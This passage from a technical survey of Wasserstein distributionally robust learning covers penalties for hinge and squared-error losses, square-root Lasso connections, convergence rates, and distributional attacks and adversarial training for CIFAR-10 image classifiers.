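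$$S_n\big(1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)<1-\frac{M_*}{\|\theta\|_*\sqrt n}.$$

With 10,000 points and $\|\theta\|_*=M_*$, this holds whenever fewer than 99% of the sample points have low signed scores, so estimating the share from the data is nearly always worth the small extra error.

The cancellation requires unlimited movement and a loss whose slope stays at its maximum far from the data. With bounded inputs, the order-1 penalty depends on where the points lie, and the learner must estimate it too. The hinge loss penalty at order 2 also depends on the data and must be estimated. In the example, it depends on the square root of the share of points that are vulnerable.

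### Using both penalties

Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, combine the two notions of robustness because they address different problems. An attacker will perturb future inputs, and the training sample imperfectly represents the distribution those inputs come from. Adversarial training deals with the first problem but often suffers from *robust overfitting*, in which a model withstands attacks on its training data much better than attacks on new data. They argue that increasing the adversarial radius is a poor remedy because an infinite-order ball usually has to be very large to give a useful guarantee against sampling error.

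They therefore minimise the worst adversarial risk over all distributions within an order-1 distance of the sample. The problem is tractable because the logistic loss under attack is still convex and Lipschitz. The same reasoning applies to the hinge loss. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ only moves the threshold, so if both radii use the same norm and labels stay fixed, an order-1 radius $\eta$ adds its usual penalty:

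$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P_n)\le\eta}R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon;Q)=R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon;P_n)+\eta\|\theta\|_* .$$

For the ten points with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the combined risk is $0.03+0.02=0.05$, compared with 0.21 from using order 1 with radius 0.1 for everything.

Selvi and colleagues also try to make the order-1 ball less conservative. If a second data set comes from a similar distribution, the true distribution should lie near both samples, so the learner need only consider distributions in the intersection of two balls. The exact problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist, and they solve a convex approximation instead. Their method outperformed their chosen benchmarks on standard data sets.

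## Linear regression with squared error

The squared error $(y-\theta^\top x)^2$ gets steeper as a prediction gets worse, so an attacker gains more from moving a badly predicted input than a well-predicted one. Only an attacker with a budget shared across inputs can exploit this difference. Stefansson and colleagues analyse the resulting risks for every order from 2 to infinity. Below order 2, the robust risk is infinite unless every weight is zero.

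### A budget for each data point

Let $r_i=y_i-\theta^\top x_i$ be the *residual* of data point $i$, the part of the output that the model fails to predict. Moving the input by a distance $t_i$ can increase the residual's absolute value by at most $t_i\|\theta\|_*$. Theorem 1 of Stefansson and colleagues states that for $2\le p\le\infty$

$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\sup_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_*\big)^2,$$

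where the supremum is over all $t_i\ge0$ whose $p$-th power mean is at most $\varepsilon$. The robust risk is therefore an adversarial risk in which each data point has its own budget $t_i$, and a single constraint links the budgets. At infinite order, every $t_i$ equals $\varepsilon$.

The proof starts from the dual formula, which for this loss becomes

$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{t\ge0}\big[(|r_i|+t\|\theta\|_*)^2-\lambda t^p\big]\Big\}.$$

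Now let $\nu_i=t_i^p$ be the amount of the shared budget that data point $i$ uses. Its squared error after the attack is

$$r_i^2+2|r_i|\,\|\theta\|_*\,\nu_i^{1/p}+\|\theta\|_*^2\,\nu_i^{2/p}.$$

For $p\ge2$, neither exponent exceeds 1, so this expression is concave in $\nu_i$. The attacker in Theorem 1 thus maximises a concave function under one linear constraint on the $\nu_i$. Strong duality holds for such problems, so we can replace the constraint with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of budget and minimise over $\lambda$, which gives the dual formula.

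Concavity also explains why splitting a data point doesn't help the adversary here, although it does with the 0–1 loss. By Jensen's inequality, moving two halves of a point different distances gains no more than moving the whole point with the same total budget.

### The penalties at order 2 and infinity

At order 2, the triangle inequality solves the attacker's problem. The root mean square of the sums $|r_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_*$ is at most the root mean square of the residuals plus $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. As with the squared hinge loss, the attacker reaches this limit by making each movement proportional to the error, here $|r_i|$. Hence

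$$R_2(\varepsilon)=\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\Bigg)^2,\qquad R_\infty(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2 .$$

Expanding the squares and subtracting the ordinary risk leaves the penalties:

$$\text{order 2:}\quad 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,\qquad \text{order }\infty:\quad 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2 .$$

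The two penalties differ only in that the first uses the root mean square residual and the second uses the mean absolute residual. They are equal if all residuals have the same absolute value. For normally distributed residuals, the mean absolute value is about 0.8 times the root mean square, so the first penalty is about 25% larger at order 2. A few large residuals can make the difference much greater. For example, if one residual in a hundred is 10 and the rest are 0.1, the root mean square is about 1.0 and the mean absolute value is about 0.2.

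The orders in between have no closed formula, but Stefansson and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form, with the $p^*$-th power mean of the residuals in the first term.

Suppose two data points have residuals 0 and 2, with $\|\theta\|_*=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The ordinary risk is $(0+4)/2=2$. At infinite order, both residuals grow by 1, and the risk is $(1+9)/2=5$. At order 2, the attacker leaves the point with residual 0 alone and moves the other by $\sqrt2$, which gives a risk of $(\sqrt2+1)^2\approx5.83$. For other orders, we can solve the attacker's problem numerically.

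| Order $p$ | Budget for residual 0 | Budget for residual 2 | Penalty | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.83 | 5.83 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.24 | 3.35 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 3.21 | 5.21 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 3.12 | 5.12 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The order-2 penalty is 1.28 times the penalty at infinite order. The ratio is about 1.4 at radius 0.1 but only 1.07 at radius 10, because both penalties include the term $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$, which dominates at large radii.

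### Two known methods at the two ends

If the largest change in any coordinate measures the movement of an input, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, $\|\theta\|_1$. Minimising $R_2(\varepsilon)$ is then the same as minimising

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1 ,$$

since squaring a non-negative quantity does not change where its minimum lies. This is the *square-root Lasso*, which Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, proposed for problems with many inputs, of which only a few matter. It is a variant of the Lasso, a standard method that adds a multiple of $\|\theta\|_1$ to the mean squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, made the connection with order 2.

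At infinite order, the method is adversarial linear regression. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) compared it with the Lasso in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, using data on ten input variables from 442 diabetes patients. As they varied the strength of each penalty, the two methods produced almost the same sequence of weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues also recall an older description of the square-root Lasso, by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, in which the attacker has a separate budget for each feature rather than for each data point. The attacker may change a feature by different amounts across the sample, as long as the root mean square of those changes is at most $\varepsilon$. This attacker causes the same worst-case loss as the order-2 attacker, who has one budget for the whole sample but may change all the features of an input at once.

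### How accurate the fitted model is

A larger penalty might be expected to slow learning. To study this, Stefansson and colleagues assume that the data follow $y_i=\theta_0^\top x_i+e_i$, with true weights $\theta_0$ and noise $e_i$. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the robust risk on the sample. They bound its *in-sample error*,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(x_i^\top(\hat\theta-\theta_0)\big)^2,$$

the mean squared difference between the predictions of the fitted and true models on the sample's inputs. This measures accuracy without an attack.

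Let $m$ be the $p^*$-th power mean of the absolute noise values $|e_i|$. Their Theorem 2 states that the in-sample error is at most

$$6\varepsilon m\|\theta_0\|_*+2\varepsilon^2\|\theta_0\|_*^2\qquad\text{if}\qquad\varepsilon>\frac2m\,\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_ix_i\Big\| .$$

The condition makes the radius large enough to outweigh chance correlations between the noise and the inputs, which could otherwise lead the model to fit the noise. The proof uses the fact that the robust risk of $\hat\theta$ is at most that of $\theta_0$, because $\hat\theta$ is the minimiser. This bounds the in-sample error by the penalty at $\theta_0$ plus the amount by which $\hat\theta$ fits the noise. The condition limits both that amount and the size of $\hat\theta$.

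For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, chance correlations shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. The radius and the error bound can shrink at the same rate, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of inputs $d$. This holds for every order from 2 to infinity. Ribeiro and colleagues had already proved this rate for infinite order.

The proof has a gap for orders strictly between 2 and infinity. To bound the size of $\hat\theta$, Stefansson and colleagues replace the sum $\sum_i|e_i|t_i$, in which the $t_i$ are the worst-case budgets for $\theta_0$, with its largest possible value. But they multiply the sum by $\|\theta_0\|_*-\|\hat\theta\|_*$, which is negative if the fitted weights are larger than the true ones, and the replacement then reverses the inequality. At order 2 and at infinite order, the budgets already attain the largest value, so the step is valid. For the other orders, we can instead use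 budgets with $t_i^p$ proportional to $|e_i|^{p^*}$, which attain the largest value by construction. The rest of the argument gives the same bound with the same constants.

### A faster rate for sparse models

The error can shrink like $1/n$ if the inputs satisfy a *restricted eigenvalue condition*. Suppose that only $s$ of the true weights are nonzero. The condition requires a constant $\kappa>0$ such that

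$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i^\top v)^2\ \ge\ \kappa^2\|v\|_2^2$$

for every vector $v$ that has at least a quarter of its total absolute weight on some set of $s$ coordinates. Roughly, no combination of inputs dominated by a few of them may nearly cancel out across the sample. If two inputs are almost identical, their difference is such a combination, and the data barely reveal how to divide the weight between them.

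Under this condition, Stefansson and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ for every order from 2 to infinity, with movement measured by the largest change in any coordinate. A radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ then gives an error of order $1/n$. This proof has the same gap, and the same choice of budgets closes it. Their bound contains a factor $s^2$ because they bound the sum of $s$ absolute values by $s$ times their Euclidean length. The sharp factor is $\sqrt s$, and using it reduces $s^2$ to $s$.

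For squared error too, the rates at both ends of the range of orders were already known. Belloni and colleagues proved a squared error of order $s\log(d)/n$ for the square-root Lasso, under Gaussian and many other kinds of noise. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, proved the same rate for adversarial regression. They point out that no method can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor for all sparse models. This limit therefore also holds at the intermediate orders.

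### No need to know the noise level

With the ordinary Lasso, the right penalty depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise. Doubling the noise doubles its chance covariance with the input variables, so the penalty must double too. Estimating $\sigma$ is difficult when there are more input variables than data points.

The robust penalties adjust to the noise automatically, because they multiply $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ by the typical size of the residuals. In the condition on the radius above, doubling the noise doubles both the correlation and $m$, so their ratio does not change. Stefansson and colleagues show that this property, called *pivotality*, also holds for every order between the two ends. For inputs with coordinates of size at most $M$, they set the radius to $KM\sqrt{\ln(d/\gamma)/n}$, where $4\gamma$ is the allowed failure probability and $K$ is a constant above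 $2\sqrt\pi\approx3.5$.

Belloni and colleagues tested the property at order 2 with 100 data points and 500 inputs, of which five had true weights of 1 and the rest had no effect. Their rule gives a radius of about 0.43 at every noise level. For noise levels from 0.25 to 3, the square-root Lasso predicted only slightly less accurately than a Lasso that used the true $\sigma$. The difference arose because the square-root Lasso's residuals, which set the strength of its penalty, were about 20% larger than the noise.

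### Why a stricter requirement need not slow learning

For Gaussian noise, $m$ lies between $0.8\sigma$ at infinite order and $\sigma$ at order 2. Changing the order therefore changes the main part of the penalty at the true weights by at most a quarter, whatever the sample size. A learner could cancel this difference by adjusting the radius. For example, a radius of 0.125 at infinite order penalises the weights about as much as a radius of 0.1 at order 2.

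*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) supports this picture at infinite order with an exact result for large samples. It keeps the number of inputs fixed and lets the radius shrink as the sample size $n$ grows. If the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, the estimation error does too, and the limiting distribution of the estimate resembles that of the Lasso, with a penalty proportional to the mean absolute noise. A weight whose true value is zero then has a positive probability of being estimated as exactly zero. If the radius shrinks faster, the penalty has no effect in the limit, and if the radius shrinks more slowly, the estimation error does too.

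The results at intermediate orders are only upper bounds. They show that a stricter robustness requirement need not worsen the rate, but not that all orders are equally accurate on a given data set. The bounds can also be very loose. In one example, there are 10,000 data points and 100 independent inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Three inputs have true weights of 1, the rest have weights of 0, and $\sigma=0.5$. With $K=4$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the radius is 0.12 and the general bound is about 1.4, while a model that always predicts zero has an in-sample error of only about 1.

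### Simulations at four orders

Stefansson and colleagues simulated orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity, with ten runs for each sample size $n$. The first experiment used ten independent inputs, uniform between −1 and 1. Five had true weights of 3 and five had true weights of 0, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The error fell like $1/n$ at all four orders.

The second experiment used two inputs with true weights 2 and −1 and a correlation of $1-3/\sqrt n$, so the inputs became nearly identical as the sample grew. This violates the restricted eigenvalue condition, and the error fell only like $n^{-1/2}$, again at every order. We can see why by comparing the true weights with the weights 1 and 0, which have an in-sample error of exactly $6/\sqrt n$ but absolute values that sum to 1 instead of 3. The penalty is proportional to a radius that also shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the reduction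 in penalty remains comparable to this error.

These experiments confirm the predicted rates but show no benefit from robust training. Ordinary least squares has an expected in-sample error of $\sigma^2d/n$, which is $2.5/n$ in the first experiment and $0.5/n$ in the second. In the second, the penalty itself causes the slow rate. Stefansson and colleagues suggest looking for cases where the choice of order changes the error significantly. Noise with occasional very large values is a natural candidate, because the power means then differ most.

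### Very large and very small radii

The order does affect the radius at which the model stops using its inputs. All weights are zero at the minimum of the robust risk exactly when

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\big\|\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i\big\|}{\big(\frac1n\sum_i|y_i|^{p^*}\big)^{1/p^*}} .$$

With zero weights, the residuals are the outputs. The numerator measures how quickly the squared error falls as the weights move away from zero, and the denominator measures how quickly the penalty rises. The denominator is largest at order 2, so the fitted weights become zero at a smaller radius than they do at higher orders.

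At small radii, a model with more weights than data points may *interpolate*, meaning it fits every output exactly, including the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial regression interpolates at every radius up to a positive threshold and selects the interpolating model with the smallest dual norm. The Lasso only approaches interpolation as its penalty shrinks to zero. Stefansson and colleagues extended the result to all orders from 2 upwards. The threshold is the same for every order above 2, and at order 2 it is at least as large and usually larger.

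The change at order 2 occurs because the attacker has more optimal ways to attack an interpolating model. Such a model has zero residuals, so its robust risk is $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$ at every order. Above order 2, the only worst-case attack moves all inputs equally, as in adversarial regression. At order 2, every way of dividing the full budget among the inputs does the same damage. If the model stops fitting one data point exactly, the attacker can therefore shift budget to that point without any loss, so there is less to gain from giving up interpolation.

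A small example has two data points, with inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and outputs 3 and 4, and movement measured by Euclidean length. At infinite order, the model interpolates up to a radius of 0.625, then shrinks gradually and is zero from 0.714 onward. At order 2, it jumps from a perfect fit to zero at a radius of 0.707.

Stefansson and colleagues checked the thresholds with 30 data points and 60 inputs. The training error fell to numerical precision at the predicted radii, which were the same for orders 3, 6 and infinity and larger for order 2. The weights also became zero at the predicted radius for each order.

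A positive radius thus doesn't by itself prevent a model from fitting noise. The in-sample error of an interpolating model equals the mean squared noise, which does not shrink as the sample grows. For large samples, a radius that guarantees a falling error must therefore exceed the interpolation threshold, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out for infinite order.

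## Neural networks under small perturbations

For the linear models above, the main part of each penalty depends on how steep the loss is at the data. The same is true of neural networks when the radius is small. Let $s(z)$ be the slope of the loss at data point $z$, which for a differentiable loss is $\|\nabla_x\ell(f,z)\|_*$. For every order above 1,

$$R_p(\varepsilon)-R_p(0)\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\|s\|_{p^*},\qquad\text{where}\quad \|s\|_{p^*}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,s(z)^{p^*}\Big)^{1/p^*}.$$

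The adversarial penalty is thus about $\varepsilon$ times the average slope, and the order-2 penalty is about $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square slope. As $p$ falls towards 1, the conjugate order $p^*$ goes to infinity and $\|s\|_{p^*}$ approaches the largest slope at any data point.

For squared error, the slope is $2|r_i|\,\|\theta\|_*$, and the formula gives the first term of the regression penalties. In the ten-point example for the hinge loss, the slope is $\|\theta\|_*$ at one point and zero at the other nine, which is why that penalty raises the vulnerable share to a power. The approximation is useful for large networks because nobody can compute $R_p(\varepsilon)$ exactly for them, but the gradients are easy to compute.

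### Deriving the formula

Suppose that $p\ge2$ and that the gradient of the loss changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance. By Taylor's theorem, moving an input a distance $t$ raises its loss by at most $s\,t+Ht^2/2$. Now take any coupling that stays within the budget, and average over the data. Hölder's inequality bounds the first term:

$$\mathbb{E}[s\,t]\;\le\;\|s\|_{p^*}\big(\mathbb{E}\,t^p\big)^{1/p}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|s\|_{p^*}.$$

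Because $p\ge2$, the mean of $t^2$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The penalty is therefore at most $\varepsilon\|s\|_{p^*}+H\varepsilon^2/2$.

An attacker can nearly reach this limit by moving each input in its steepest direction by

$$t(z)=\varepsilon\left(\frac{s(z)}{\|s\|_{p^*}}\right)^{p^*-1}.$$

Since $(p^*-1)p=p^*$, the $p$-th power mean of these movements is exactly $\varepsilon$. They make Hölder's inequality an equality, and the curvature of the loss can cost the attacker at most $H\varepsilon^2/2$. Hence

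$$\Big|R_p(\varepsilon)-R_p(0)-\varepsilon\|s\|_{p^*}\Big|\;\le\;\tfrac12H\varepsilon^2\qquad(p\ge2).$$

Linear regression attains the upper limit at order 2 and at infinite order. There $H=2\|\theta\|_*^2$, and $H\varepsilon^2/2$ is the second term of the penalty.

The argument assumes that inputs can move in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a black pixel can only become brighter, so the relevant slope is the steepest among the permitted directions, which may be smaller than the dual norm of the gradient.

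Power means rise with their exponent, and $p^*$ falls as $p$ rises, so the approximate penalties have the same ordering as the risks. For four equally weighted inputs with slopes 1, 1, 2 and 8, the best attacks at small radii are as follows, with all numbers in multiples of $\varepsilon$:

| Order $p$ | Movements of the four inputs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.48, 1.91 | 4.18 |
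| 4 | 0.66, 0.66, 0.84, 1.33 | 3.41 |
| ∞ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

In the row for order 1, we assume that the loss is nowhere steeper than at the fourth input. The penalties are equal at all orders only if all slopes are equal.

The choice of order can change a learner's decision. In *Scenario-based Regularization*, Fonseca and Junca (2025) constructed a one-dimensional problem in which robust decisions at orders 1 and 2 had similar average losses on new data, but the order-2 decision had much larger extreme losses.

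### How fast the error shrinks

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, studied how fast the worst-case risk grows as the radius increases from zero. For orders above 1, this rate is $\|s\|_{p^*}$. Their result concerns one loss at a time, but a learner compares many models, so the approximation should be accurate for all of them at the same radius. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022) prove such a uniform result in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*. They call $\|s\|_{p^*}$ the *variation* of the loss. *Variation regularisation* minimises the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the variation.

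For smooth losses and every order above 1, they bound the error of the formula by a constant times

$$\varepsilon^{\min(2,\,p)}.$$

The radius must shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. The gradient must not change too quickly between nearby inputs, and for finite order $p$ it may differ between distant inputs by at most a multiple of their distance to the power $p-1$. This last condition stops the loss from growing faster than the distance moved to the power $p$.

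Below order 2 the error shrinks more slowly than $\varepsilon^2$, because an attacker can gain from long moves however small the radius is. Suppose all the data lie at 0 and the loss is $x^2/(1+x^2)$. The slope at 0 is zero, so the formula gives no penalty. But the attacker can move a share $(\varepsilon/D)^p$ of the probability to a distance $D$. At order 1.5 the best distance is about 0.58 at every small radius, and the true penalty is $0.57\,\varepsilon^{1.5}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 0.00057, compared with 0.0001 at order 2.

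Gao and colleagues use the loss $x^p$ for $x\ge0$, whose penalty is exactly $\varepsilon^p$, to show that the exponent $\min(2,p)$ cannot be improved for orders below 2. The gradient of this loss changes arbitrarily fast near zero, so the loss violates the smoothness condition of their lemma, but it meets a weaker condition that their proof relies on.

### Kinks in the loss

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss of such a network has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. If a data point is close to a kink, the loss may slope gently on the point's side and steeply on the other.

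Let $k(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to the nearest kink, and let $M$ be the largest jump in the gradient. An attacker who moves $z$ by $\varepsilon$ travels at most $\varepsilon-k(z)$ beyond the kink, so the jump changes the loss by at most $M(\varepsilon-k(z))$. At infinite order, the bound that Gao and colleagues prove is

$$\Big|R_\infty(\varepsilon)-R_\infty(0)-\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,s\Big|\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}H(z)+M\,\mathbb{E}\max\{0,\;\varepsilon-k(z)\},$$

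where $H(z)$ now depends on the data point. If the data have a bounded density near the kinks, a share of points proportional to $\varepsilon$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of one. Each adds at most $M\varepsilon$, so the second term is also of order $\varepsilon^2$.

Kinks are harder to handle with a finite sample. Bartl and colleagues rely on a continuous distribution, under which a data point has zero probability of lying exactly on a kink of any one fixed model. But among infinitely many models, some have kinks at or very near many of the sample points. Gao and colleagues therefore add a term that grows with the number of different groups of sample points that the models' kinks can come close to.

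The result applies to networks with one hidden layer at order 2. With $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden units and a radius proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, the formula's error is at most of order $dm/n$, up to logarithmic factors, while the penalty is of order $n^{-1/2}$. A more detailed version of the bound shows that the error is small relative to the penalty once $n$ is much larger than $dm$. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, $dm$ is about 3 million, so the bound does not guarantee that the formula is accurate there.

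At finite orders the theorem also requires the slope at every point to be at least a fixed fraction of $\|s\|_{p^*}$. A ReLU network violates this if it is flat wherever all its hidden units are off. Gao and colleagues use "leaky" units, which pass on a fraction of a negative input, but these can still cancel each other over a whole region. An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, allow flat regions. They assume a common Lipschitz constant for all the losses and require only that $\|s\|_{p^*}$ stay above some positive number for every model.

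### Why order 1 is different

At order 1 an attacker can move a tiny share of the probability very far, so slopes at the data points are not enough to determine the penalty. When all ten points in the hinge-loss example are safe, every local slope is zero, but the order-1 penalty is still $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. Gao and colleagues therefore use the *global slope* at order 1, the fastest average increase from a data point to any other input:

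$$G(x)=\sup_{x'\ne x}\frac{\max\{0,\;\ell(x')-\ell(x)\}}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

The order-1 penalty is never more than $\varepsilon$ times the largest global slope in the data.

Fonseca and Junca instead use the largest gradient at the data in the order-1 formula, which can make the penalty much too small. For example, suppose the loss is again $x^2/(1+x^2)$ and all the data are at 0.1. The slope there is 0.20, so their formula gives a penalty of $0.20\,\varepsilon$. The correct order-1 penalty is $0.55\,\varepsilon$, because moving probability from 0.1 to 0.90 raises the loss at an average rate of 0.55.

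The penalty can also be much smaller than $\varepsilon$ times the largest global slope. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the inputs are uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$ and must stay in that range, and the loss is $\max\{0,\,1-\theta(1-x)\}^2$ with $\theta\ge1$. The largest slope is $2\theta$, at $x=1$. The best attack takes every input within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of 1 and moves it to 1. At $\varepsilon=0.02$ this is the top fifth of the inputs, and for most of them the loss rises by less than $2\theta$ per unit of distance moved.

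| $\theta$ | $\varepsilon$ × largest slope | Actual order-1 penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.069 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 0.197 | 0.05 |

For a fixed $\theta$, the ratio approaches 1 as the radius shrinks, because the difference between the two penalties is only of order $\varepsilon^{3/2}$. The calculation by Gao and colleagues gives a first-order formula for a fixed $\theta$, although they remark that none exists even in that case. The difficulty is instead that no single radius is small enough for every $\theta$.

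They therefore prove only a *sandwich bound* for order 1. Suppose that, under every model, the slope of the loss is at least $\eta$ times its Lipschitz constant on at least a fixed share of the data, and that the loss does not bend downwards too sharply. With high probability, the penalty then lies between $\eta\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ times the largest global slope, apart from terms of order $\varepsilon^2$ and $1/n$. The lower bound comes from an attacker who moves a fixed share $c$ of the data, chosen from these steep points, by $\varepsilon/c$ each.

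The two sides are equal if inputs can move without limit and the loss rises at its maximum rate far from the data. These conditions hold for the linear classifiers above and some non-convex losses, but not for images with bounded pixel values.

An and Gao narrow the gap without unlimited movement. Their condition concerns how many data points have a global slope close to the Lipschitz constant. If the difference between a point's global slope and the Lipschitz constant has a positive density at zero, uniformly over the models, and the radius is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, the error is of order $n^{-2/3}$, which becomes small relative to the penalty. If a positive share of the data attains the maximum slope, the error is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors.

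### Forbidding split data points

Actual attacks on a network usually replace each image by one other image, without splitting its weight. An and Gao show in their Proposition 2 that the freedom to split hardly matters for Lipschitz losses at orders above 1. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\lambda$ is the minimising price in the dual formula, forbidding splits lowers the worst-case risk by at most

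$$\frac{2L}{n}\Big(\frac L\lambda\Big)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

We can derive this bound directly. Moving a point by $t$ gains at most $Lt$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda t^p$, so no worthwhile move is longer than $(L/\lambda)^{1/(p-1)}$. Some optimal attack splits the weight of at most one data point, and only between two destinations. Sending all of that point's weight to the nearer destination keeps the attack within budget. The two destinations are at most $2(L/\lambda)^{1/(p-1)}$ apart and the point has weight $1/n$, which gives the bound.

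When the radius $\varepsilon$ is small, $\lambda$ is about $\|s\|_{p^*}/(p\,\varepsilon^{p-1})$, because $\lambda$ is the rate at which the risk rises with the budget $\varepsilon^p$. The loss from forbidding splits is then of order $\varepsilon/n$. With 10,000 images, order 2 and a Lipschitz constant twice the root mean square slope, this loss is less than 0.2% of the penalty. The bound weakens as $p$ approaches 1, where the longest worthwhile move can be many times the radius.

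### Attacks that follow the slopes

Bai and colleagues used the formula to build a distributional attack on image classifiers. It generalises *projected gradient descent*, a standard attack that repeatedly moves an image a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then brings it back within the permitted distance. In their version, the length of each step is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{s(z)}{\|s\|_{p^*}}\right)^{p^*-1},$$

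and the projection enforces the shared budget instead of a separate limit for each image. At infinite order all the steps have the same length, and the method is ordinary projected gradient descent. At order 2, an image with twice the slope of another moves twice as far.

The CIFAR-10 networks described earlier had an average accuracy of 58% under a pointwise attack and 45% at order 2. Bai and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist changes of limited Euclidean length. At a radius of 0.5, their average accuracy was 76% under the pointwise attack and 62% at order 2. In both groups, sharing the budget across images lowered average accuracy by another 12 to 14 percentage points.

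These 2023 figures understate the damage that an order-2 attacker can do. A steep loss means that a small move changes the loss a lot, but the image may still be far from being misclassified. Le and colleagues ran the same slope-guided search on one CIFAR-10 network at radii of $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$, moved each error it found back towards the original image until it was only just an error, and only then divided the budget by choosing which images to move. Accuracy fell to 31%, compared with the 47% reported above for the original attack and 25% for their own search for nearby errors.

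The pattern also held across 18 networks. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, at order 2. Both columns use the improved division of the budget.

| Benchmark | Networks | Slope-guided search | Search for nearby errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 34 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 4 | 25 | 18 |

### Training against a shared budget

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same formula to train networks. The method extends TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the largest difference an attack can cause between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images. TRADES limits the movement of each image separately, whereas the extension sets a single order-2 Wasserstein limit on the movement of all the images together.

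A shared budget is awkward because networks learn from small batches of images, while the best movement of each image depends on the whole training set. The method estimates the root mean square slope from a random tenth of the training set and gives each batch the radius

$$\varepsilon_{\text{batch}}=\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\text{root mean square slope in the batch}}{\text{root mean square slope overall}}.$$

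A batch whose slope is 20% larger than that of the whole set therefore gets a 20% larger radius. If the network stayed fixed during a pass through the data and the slope estimate were exact, the combined attack would stay within the overall budget.

The experiments fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Zhang's and Chen's teams had trained theirs only on CIFAR-10. Gowal's team had added images from an external collection, and Cui's and Wang's teams had each used 20 million synthetic images. Fine-tuning used 40,000 original training images for at most 20 passes, with a radius of 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images before and after fine-tuning.

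| Network | No attack | Order ∞ | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| Chen | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Gowal | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| Cui | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| Wang | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

For every network, order-2 accuracy rose by 1 to 10 percentage points and accuracy without an attack fell by 1 to 4 points. Pointwise robustness improved for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and declined for the other three. The original training of those three used far more data than the fine-tuning did, which may explain the decline.

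The loss of accuracy from fine-tuning depends partly on how it is done. Fine-tuning Cui's network at a lower learning rate produced an order-2 accuracy of 57.5%, almost as high as in the table, while keeping accuracy at 91.1% without an attack and 70.3% under a pointwise attack. Retraining only the last layer of Zhang's network reduced both kinds of robustness, whereas retraining all the layers improved both.

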